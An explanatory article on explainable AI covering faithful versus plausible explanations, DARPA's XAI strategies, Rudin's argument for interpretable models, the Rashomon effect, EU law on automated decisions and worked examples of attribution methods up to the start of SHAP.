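# Explainable AI: how neural networks can be made to show their reasoning, and how far the explanations can be trusted

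## What it means for an explanation of a neural network to be faithful

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of computer science that develops methods for finding out why an AI system produced an output and telling people the reason. Most of the work concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. People in medicine, commerce, law and defence increasingly act on what these programs produce, and some of them have to answer for the result. Many methods can give a reason for an output, but that reason may not be true of the network. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes how the network arrived at its output.

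### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For a photograph, the input list holds the brightness of each pixel. For text, the program cuts the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The numbers then pass through a series of layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Under that rule, a unit that receives the numbers 2 and 3 and has weights of 0.5 and −1 gets a total of −2 and passes on 0. The list of numbers that a layer passes on is the layer's representation of the input. The last layer converts the final representation into a score for each possible answer. In a language model, the possible answers are the tokens that could come next.

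A neural network gets its weights through training, which starts from random values, runs the network on many examples and adjusts each weight slightly in whatever direction reduces a measure of error. For a language model, the usual measure is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −log p is near zero when p is close to 1 and becomes large as p approaches 0. Gunning (2017) writes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress report from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), that in a network trained on photographs, units in the first layer come to respond to simple shapes and units in later layers to complex structures and abstract concepts. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a standard measure of error does nothing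 to encourage representations that divide into units a person would recognise.

The owner of a network can read every weight and replay the calculation exactly, but this complete account of the output doesn't give a usable reason for it. In a model with eight billion weights, a single answer takes billions of multiplications, none of which has a label such as "low income" or "cloudy lung". Looking for the large weights isn't enough either, because the effect of one number depends on the others. In the unit above, raising the first input from 2 to 3 changes nothing because the total stays below zero, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds 0.5 to the unit's output.

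An explanation of a neural network has to leave out nearly all of the network's computation, and those omissions can make it wrong. Earlier AI systems had this problem to a lesser degree because they drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, notes that a trace of those inferences could serve as the basis of an explanation. Even so, Gunning and Aha observed in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that users of the early systems needed more than a summary of the inner workings.

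### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and it can have either property without the other.

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. The bank's old records show that borrowers from one postal district often defaulted, and the network trained on them relies heavily on the postal code. A second program, trained on explanations that loan officers wrote in the past, adds a sentence to every refusal. An applicant from that district who also has large debts is told, "Your monthly debts are high relative to your income." She and the loan officer both believe this explanation, but her debts had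 little to do with the network's decision. Halving the debts on her form hardly changes the score, while changing only the postal code turns the refusal into an approval.

The sentence is convincing partly because large debts are a sound reason to refuse a loan. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns that an explanation may give a correct argument for the task without describing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg single out text generators like the bank's as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They consider the stakes highest when someone relies on the explanation as a true account. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to reflect the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. *Aligning Faithful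 Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as itself an ethical issue.

Some obvious tests of an explanation do not measure its faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by how an explanation looks, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with an expert's also fails, because the model may have been wrong, and a faithful account of a mistake will not resemble good reasoning. An explanation can even help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and reject the silly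 ones, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests of faithfulness in use and found no agreed definition behind them, only assumptions that researchers seldom stated. Some tests rely on the assumption that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Others rely on the assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. Methods that score the parts of an input also rely on the assumption that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse these assumptions, and there is reason to doubt them. Two computer programs can sort every list into the same order by different procedures, and in the bank's network the effect of a large debt may well depend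 on the income reported next to it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected that researchers mostly used the assumptions to find one counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Every explanation discards information, so it will always depart from the model on some input, and every method fails by that standard. They called instead for assessing faithfulness by degree, based on how far one can rely on a method for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

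### One decision or the whole model

An applicant refused by a bank wants to know why the network made that one decision, while the bank's auditor wants to know whether postal codes matter across all applications and for which customers the network tends to be wrong. DARPA's 2016 call covered both explaining individual decisions and understanding a system's overall strengths and weaknesses.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. An explanation that attributes a single refusal to the postal code may hold only for applications with similar figures; the postal code might make no difference for a person with no income. A ranking of the form's entries by average importance can be correct for the bank's customers as a whole but wrong about this applicant. Anyone testing an explanation therefore first needs to know which inputs it covers.

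### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

The bank's refusal sentences are post-hoc explanations because the bank produced them for a network it had trained without regard to explanation. It could instead have trained a network whose middle layer holds a few named quantities, such as debt relative to income, and whose final score depends on them. Reading those quantities would give a built-in explanation, which comes from parts of the network that people can read and that help produce the output.

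Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations built into a network need the same tests of faithfulness as post-hoc ones, even if the network is called "inherently interpretable". They cite attention as a cautionary example. Attention is a mechanism by which a network computes, for each word, how much to draw on every other word. Because these amounts are part of the calculation, researchers took them for an explanation, until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on whether they showed what mattered to the output.

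### Five conditions that a test can check

Madsen and his co-authors at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be explainable, have tried to define faithfulness through conditions that can be checked. Their definition covers explanations that attribute a specific amount of an output score to each word or concept. A concept here is a property with a human-readable name that is tied to a variable inside the network. Each number implies a prediction about the effect of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an internal value.

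Agreement is the condition that these predictions come true. In symbols,

|D − P| ≤ ξ,

where D is the change in the output score that one observes after the intervention, P is the change that the explanation predicts beforehand, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a stated tolerance. Say that an explanation attributes 2.0 points of the applicant's refusal score to her postal code. It predicts that the score will fall by 2.0 without the code. Someone removes the code, runs the network again and sees a fall of 1.7. The error of 0.3 satisfies a tolerance of 0.5 but not one of 0.1. An explanation that attributed the same 2.0 points to her debts, when removing them lowers the score by only 0.1, would miss by 1.9 and fail under both.

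Removing a postal code means putting something in its place, and the replacement can make the test invalid. If the bank's staff enter a row of zeros and no application in the training data contained one, the new score may reflect the network's response to an unfamiliar input rather than the role of the code. An intervention is valid only if training prepared the network for the state it creates. For text, Madsen and colleagues meet this condition by replacing words with a special mask during training, so that a masked word is later a familiar input. For concepts, they require any altered value to stay within the range that the network has produced or received before.

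A third condition, called nativeness, is that the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output. Researchers often train a small classifier, known as a probe, to read a property off a representation. A probe might recover an applicant's age with perfect accuracy even though the rest of the network does not use it, and an explanation based on age would then fail this condition.

The remaining conditions concern the words and the completeness of the account. The human description of each variable must be accurate. And the variables together must have enough coverage, meaning that they account for at least a stated share of the output, with the remainder reported openly. The second requirement matters because one can always write

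output score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder.

If the concepts supply 0.5 points of a score of 10, the equation is exact and the explanation nearly worthless.

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation is right about what a variable does. Accurate description and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which means that the words are right about what the variable holds and that the named variables carry enough of the output to matter. An explanation can have one without the other. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, which is known as concept leakage. A causally faithful explanation can correctly predict what happens to the output when someone changes that variable, while its reader wrongly believes that only sport was involved.

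These conditions are more precise than "reflects the model's reasoning", but whoever applies them must still choose the tolerance and the interventions, and a generous choice makes the test easy to pass. An explanation can also agree with the network through arithmetic alone. If a network computes its output by adding up concept contributions, deleting a contribution of 1.2 lowers the total by exactly 1.2, but this doesn't show how the earlier layers arrived at 1.2. Madsen and colleagues accept the limit and describe their guarantee as targeted at particular questions, without claiming that people can understand the whole model.

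Guide Labs has a stake in the definition because it designed its own language model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy it. Ordinary language models are not usually trained on text with masked words, so the validity condition counts against most explanations that work by removing words from the input. The company concedes that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but objects that standard training does not guarantee it. Other researchers use other tests, and the results do not always match. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that each test is a proxy for a process nobody observes directly, that the tests rest on different assumptions, and that verdicts vary across tasks and models. It calls faithfulness an "open validation problem". The Guide Labs conditions are best read as one proposal among several, useful because they distinguish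 kinds of failure that had been grouped under one word.

### DARPA's three strategies

Much of the vocabulary for classifying explanation methods comes from a DARPA research programme. The agency formulated the programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built systems, which DARPA evaluated largely by how well the explanations served their users. In its 2016 call, DARPA had suggested three strategies but stated that they did not cover every possibility.

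Deep explanation means changing a neural network, or adding to it, so that it learns more readable features or generates explanations. Gunning's 2017 report shows four routes: attention, networks assembled from modules with separate subtasks, the identification of what individual units respond to, and training a network to explain. In the report's example of the last route, a caption identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Two later methods also count as deep explanation. Concept bottleneck networks, from 2020, first estimate named properties and then compute the answer from them. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers applied to language models from 2023, are auxiliary networks that break a trained model's representations into a large set of features, few of them active at once. Deep explanation also included a forerunner of today's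 work on tracing computations through a network, an "audit trail" that marked the most strongly activated path leading to an output. However, the output does not necessarily depend on that path, and only an intervention can show that it does.

Deep explanation covers both built-in and post-hoc explanations. A module that locates objects is built in because it is part of the network's calculation, while captions written by a second network are post-hoc because that network plays no part in the first one's calculation.

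DARPA's "interpretable models" strategy was to learn more structured models, such as lists of if-then rules and models of cause and effect, instead of opaque ones. DARPA expected that the structured models might perform less well. Concept bottlenecks share this strategy's aim, since their final step is often a weighted sum that a person can follow. But the earlier steps are still an ordinary neural network, so concept bottlenecks fall between the two headings.

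Model induction treats the original model as a black box. The researcher varies the inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model that approximates the original's behaviour. DARPA's example was a 2016 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. The best-known later relative is SHAP (2017), which replaces parts of an input with reference values and measures the change in the output. A team at Texas A&M University trained simple "mimic" models alongside deep ones for the same purpose. Some other methods match this description less closely. Input scores based on gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, need access to the network's interior, and one team used them as part of a deep explanation system. DARPA's programme also listed Rutgers University's method under model induction, although it explains a model by selecting informative examples from the training data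 rather than by producing a simpler model.

None of the three strategies included the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced the technique in 2021 and 2022, when most of the programme's work was finished. The nearest ideas in the 2016 call were a second network that would write explanations and the use of story generation to "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning. In a chain of thought, the model that answers also writes the account and then uses it as input when computing the answer, so the text may influence the answer in a way that a separate caption cannot. But ordinary training does not ensure that the text matches the model's internal computation, according to Madsen and colleagues, so a plausible chain of thought may still be unfaithful.

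## Deciding what to explain and whether to build the explanation in

Anyone who needs an explanation must decide what question it should answer before choosing a method. Those who control the network must also decide whether to explain it as it is or train a more readable one. Researchers disagree sharply about this second decision.

### Four different questions

The refused loan applicant asked about one decision, while the bank's auditor asked about the whole network. The applicant may also want to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would reverse the output. That change doesn't have to involve the main reason for the refusal. An applicant just below the bank's threshold might get her loan by paying off $1,000 of debt, even though her postal code lowered her score by many more points than the debt did.

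Scientists often want to understand the phenomenon a model predicts, which Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes from understanding the model itself. The paper describes a study in which researchers trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue to learn about type 2 diabetes. The best network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the beta cells that traditional accounts of the disease emphasise. Explanations of the networks also led the researchers to look at fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. They measured the distances and found that fat cells lay closer to the islets in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

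### From the model to the world

The diabetes researchers would have needed those measurements even with a better network and a better explanation. Oh and Jin (2026) give a general argument for this in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the way the model reaches its predictions matches the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so passing both cannot establish a claim about causes or mechanisms.

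Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases, each harder to detect than the last. The first is a real study of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output, highlighted the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. The researchers confirmed the markers' influence by swapping them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanations were faithful, but recognizing that the markers had nothing to do with the disease required knowledge of the data and of radiology.

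Suppose the misleading feature is the patient's posture during the X-ray, and that it goes together with the disease in every population available for testing. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on lung damage then make identical predictions, so further testing on such patients can't distinguish them. A faithful explanation might identify posture, but the reader would still need to know from elsewhere that posture is not a symptom. Testing the network on a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture could show which feature it uses, but researchers would have to create that case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone alike.

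In the last case the model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading feature. Two such models can still compute the same answers through different internal steps, with only one model's steps resembling the phenomenon. Both models can have perfectly faithful explanations, so a scientist who has the one that resembles the phenomenon has a true belief about the mechanism only by luck.

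Designers could build causal knowledge into the network so that it has to follow the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin reply that the structure then comes from the designer's assumption, not from the explanation. They do accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which other evidence must then support, as in the diabetes study. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't affect the loan applicant, who asked about the bank's model, not about why people default. The argument also applies to readable models, since a short list of rules can predict default without describing its causes.

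### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

People who do want to know about the model mainly disagree about whether to explain an opaque model at all. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour.

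Rudin argues that if the second model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that does not replace the black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot rely on it for any particular decision. Rudin concludes that the user cannot trust the black box either.

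Closer agreement would not solve the problem, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not.

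People can follow how an interpretable model works, by contrast, so the model itself is a faithful explanation. Rudin therefore wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

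CORELS keeps its list short by searching for the rules that minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ (lambda) is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin concedes that such searches are computationally hard and that building a readable model takes expertise many organisations lack.

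The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it looks. Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a machine learning model and that, according to its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it. The three rules show that courts can do without a secret questionnaire, but not that simple rules could replace a network that reads X-rays.

### Replies to Rudin

An explanation can leave things out and still be true. The statement "Without the postal code, this score would fall by 2.0 points" may be exactly right, although nobody could rebuild the network from it. By the Guide Labs conditions, it has full agreement and low coverage. The claim that explanations must be wrong depends on treating every explanation as a full copy of the model.

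Some philosophers also defend explanations that are partly false. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) points out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth and that deliberate distortions are common in scientific models. But a physicist who ignores friction usually knows when friction matters, so Oh asks users to stay aware of where an explanation departs from the model. Users often cannot do this with a copy that agrees with a black box 90% of the time, so this part of Rudin's objection still holds.

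Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, answer that people rely on doctors' explanations even though these often don't match how the doctors reached their judgements. They cite a 2024 study in which radiologists identified lung lesions more accurately when they had saliency maps. This result is a good reason to use the maps, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful.

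Rudin's proposal also works best when the inputs already mean something to people, as age and prior offences do. She acknowledges that a short rule about individual pixels would be useless, so for images she recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with stored prototypes, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and add up the similarities. A person can follow the addition, but the network computes each similarity from pixels through layers that nobody can read, so the built-in explanation covers the last step better than the earlier ones.

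Many people who need an explanation cannot choose the model. A hospital may have bought its model, and a journalist may only be able to submit inputs to one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that post-hoc methods appeal partly because they apply to any model. Rudin suggests addressing the problem through policy, by banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists or, less strictly, by making organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

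Until something like that happens, outsiders will often depend on explanations from the model's owner, who may benefit from a particular answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that such explanations are so ambiguous that an owner can devise explanations nobody can contest, even without targeting a particular explanation method. An applicant in a dispute with her bank should therefore want someone independent to produce the explanation, or at least test it.

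### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

If readable models made many more mistakes, Rudin's proposal would be hard to accept in medicine or criminal justice. A DARPA chart helped spread the belief that they do. It ranks neural networks highest for performance and decision trees highest for explainability, with other techniques in between. Gunning and Aha describe the chart as "notional", meaning that it illustrates a supposed tendency and plots no measurements. Rudin objects that the axes have no units and that it would be unfair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 neural network.

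Rudin says that interpretable models and black boxes often don't differ significantly in accuracy on tables of meaningful quantities. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more, because the team could then find and fix errors in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, interpretable models did as well as black boxes, although the organisers had asked for a black box with an explanation.

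Later results mostly show interpretable models performing only slightly worse than opaque ones. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input. The black box had an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that computes each prediction as a weighted average of the answers for training examples. Its accuracy came within 0.2% of an opaque model's on 55 datasets. A user can see which examples influenced a prediction, but a neural network still produces the representations that determine the weights.

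Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer. So DARPA's chart is a poor guide for tables of data, and Rudin is right that people should measure the trade-off before assuming it. These results provide little evidence about images or text, where a readable network must first extract quantities that people can name.

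### The Rashomon effect

Rudin offers a reason why accurate, readable models might be common. The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that very different models often predict equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss, a measure of error, is within a chosen margin of the best:

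L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L*.

Here L(f) is the loss of model f, L* is the lowest observed loss, and ε (epsilon) is the margin. If the lowest loss is 0.20 and the margin is 5%, every model with a loss of up to 0.21 belongs to the set.

Limited data cannot single out one best model, so the set may be large and varied. Rudin argues that a large set probably includes some simple models. The conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for any given task, and finding one may be difficult. It does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that only a black box will work, and they should at least have looked for a readable model.

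The same effect limits what any explanation can show. One bank's network may rely on postal codes while an equally accurate one relies on income. Faithful explanations of the two networks should differ, so their disagreement is not evidence that either is wrong, but neither explains why people default. Interpretable models have the same problem. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) notes that equally good models can give different predictions for the same person. An applicant who can read every rule behind her refusal may still ask why the bank did not choose an equally accurate model that would have approved her.

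### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract of €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complex the system is, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. A national court may accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority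 or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, because a merely plausible reason would not meet them. This mattered because the agency had given the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case had also asked whether the customer must receive enough information to check that the decision really rested on what she was told. The ruling does not expressly require that, and it sets no test of faithfulness or tolerance for error.

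### Practical criteria

Access to the weights determines which post-hoc methods are possible. Researchers without the weights can only vary the inputs, while those who have them can also alter values inside the network and trace how these affect the answer.

Building in an explanation usually requires the freedom, data and money to retrain the model. It may also require labels for the intermediate steps. A network that first estimates debt relative to income needs training examples that record that ratio as well as whether the borrower repaid. The ratio is easy to calculate, but for X-rays a radiologist may have to label every finding. For text, Madsen and colleagues found no suitable library of concepts, so they built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens using over 33,000 concepts.

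The harm a wrong explanation could do should determine how much of this effort is worthwhile. An engineer looking for a bug can start from a rough post-hoc explanation, because she will test her suspicion before changing anything. A judge or a loan applicant usually cannot test an explanation this way. In such cases, an organisation that controls its model should first train a readable one and compare its accuracy with the black box's. If it keeps the black box, it should make only limited claims about the model's reasons and test those claims by intervention.

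## Explaining an existing network by scoring or changing its inputs

Most post-hoc methods measure how the output responds to changes in the input, then give each part of the input an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Many of these methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference value that represents the absence of an input part. Other post-hoc methods fit a simpler model to the whole network or search for a changed input that reverses the decision. Two methods can give different explanations of the same decision without either being mistaken, because they measure different things.

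### Two functions small enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank's network receives two facts about an applicant. The input x₁ is 1 if she has missed payments and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if she has large debts and 0 if not. An output of 1 means refusal and 0 means approval. The network might compute either of these functions:

capped sum: f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

product: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

The bank refuses applicants with at least one warning sign if it uses the capped sum, but only those with both if it uses the product. Both functions output 1 for an applicant with both signs, at (1, 1), and 0 for the baseline (0, 0), a customer with neither. But clearing her debts would get the applicant the loan only under the product.

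### Gradient maps

A gradient map scores each input by the rate at which the output changes with it:

score of input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the change in the output per unit of change in xᵢ, for a very small change with the other inputs held fixed. The user picks one output, such as the score for "cat", and runs the network. Software then works backwards from that output to the inputs, one layer at a time, multiplying the rates of change. For a photograph, this gives a number for every pixel, which the user can draw as a heat map. The user can keep or drop the signs of these numbers. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the value of its input.

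At (1, 1), both gradients of the capped sum are 0, because the inputs add up to 2 and the cap holds the output at 1 when either input changes slightly. For the product, the gradient for each input equals the other input, so both scores are 1.

Gradient scores are only guaranteed to predict the effect of a very small change to an input. Madsen and colleagues point out that people usually want to know the effect of removing an input or changing it substantially, which a gradient predicts only if the network is roughly linear over the whole change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, illustrate the problem with the function 1 − e^(−5x). Its value rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so a gradient score would make the input look almost irrelevant.

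Gradient maps of images also tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. If the user keeps the signs of the gradients, this average is the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. The cleaner map therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that made the decision, and the size of the difference depends on how much noise the user adds.

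### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map for convolutional networks, which slide the same small sets of weights across an image. Each set of weights yields a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and weights each map by its average gradient:

weight of map k = average over all positions of ∂f/∂Aₖ

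heat at a position = max(0, sum over k of weight of map k × Aₖ at that position)

Aₖ stands for the numbers in feature map k. Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −1. At a position where they hold 3 and 1, the heat is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. Where they hold 1 and 2, the total is −1.5, so Grad-CAM sets the heat to 0. The user chooses which class to explain and which layer to use, then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. In many common designs, the last convolutional layer has a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so the heat map can show a region but not an edge or a small spot.

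Treating x₁ and x₂ as two feature maps with one position each gives a heat of 0 for the capped sum and 2 for the product. Because Grad-CAM relies on gradients, it can miss features that matter where the output is flat, and its scores need not add up to any particular total. Averaging the gradients can also cause errors. If a map's gradient is 1 at one position and −1 at another, the average is 0 and Grad-CAM ignores the map, although it matters at both positions. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying the value at each position by its own gradient before adding up the maps.

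### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. The user replaces one part of the input, runs the network again and subtracts:

score of part p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

For an image, the part replaced is a square patch that the user slides across the picture. Moving a 32-pixel patch across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 625 runs of the network. The user chooses the patch size, the step and the replacement, such as grey, black or a blurred copy of the image.

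Removing either warning sign from the capped sum leaves the output at 1, so both signs score 0. Removing either one from the product lowers the output to 0, so both score 1. Each score correctly measures the effect of the replacement that produced it, but not the effect of removing several parts together. A patch covering both inputs of the capped sum would score 1. Similarly, covering one wheel in a photograph of a bicycle might not change the network's output, because the other wheel is enough to identify the bicycle.

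### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed the problem of flat stretches by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For input x and baseline x′, their formula is

score of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the difference between xᵢ and its baseline value.

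In the two-input example, the line passes through the points (α, α). The capped sum has a gradient of 1 for each input until α reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so the average is ½. The product has a gradient of α for each input, which also averages ½. Each input therefore gets a score of ½ under both functions.

Integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Over each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each input's gradient times the change in that input, and adding up all the steps gives the total change. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. In the product example, four steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, give each input a score of 0.625, so the scores add up to 1.25 instead of 1. A hundred steps give 0.505 each. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the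 sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is off.

They also showed how the scores can expose faults. A network that sorted questions by the kind of answer they require treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a design flaw that made the network treat such atoms alike.

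Completeness doesn't determine which path to follow. Any smooth path gives the right total, but the path affects how that total is divided among the inputs. If the calculation for the product first raises x₁ from 0 to 1 and then raises x₂, all the credit goes to x₂, since x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cautions that the gradients may not exist everywhere on the path if the network's function has sharp bends. The function max(x₁, x₂), for example, has a bend along the entire line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

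Integrated gradients also depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input always get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this an advantage and criticise two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, for lacking it. But when two internal procedures would produce the same outputs, integrated gradients cannot show which one the network used.

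### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains any classifier by fitting a simple model to its behavior near one input. The user only needs to be able to run the network.

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Create random variants in which some parts are missing. In an image, the average of the neighbouring pixels can fill a missing patch.
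3. Run the network on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original. The rule for this is called the kernel, and its width determines how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit the linear formula g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing.

The fit minimises

sum over variants of weight × (network's output − g(z))² + penalty for complexity

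and the coefficients φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the scores. The penalty keeps most of them at zero so that a person can read the result.

The scores can depend heavily on the kernel width. Suppose the weight is multiplied by r for each missing part, and the user fits the formula without a penalty to all four combinations of the two warning signs. Each score is then r/(1 + r) for the capped sum and 1/(1 + r) for the product. With r = 1, every variant counts equally and all the scores are ½. With r = 0.1, the scores are about 0.09 for the capped sum and 0.91 for the product, close to those from single removals. Neither width is wrong, but the explanation is incomplete unless the user reports which one they chose.

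LIME guarantees only that its formula scores best among formulas of the same form, given the chosen variants, weights and penalty. That formula may still fit badly, so users should report the error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses that the random sampling also adds uncertainty. Repeating the procedure with new variants shows how much the scores change. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the variants may all lie on a flat stretch of the function, and LIME then misses an important input just as a gradient does.

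### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) replaces LIME's choice of weights with a rule from game theory that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. For a network, the rule adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

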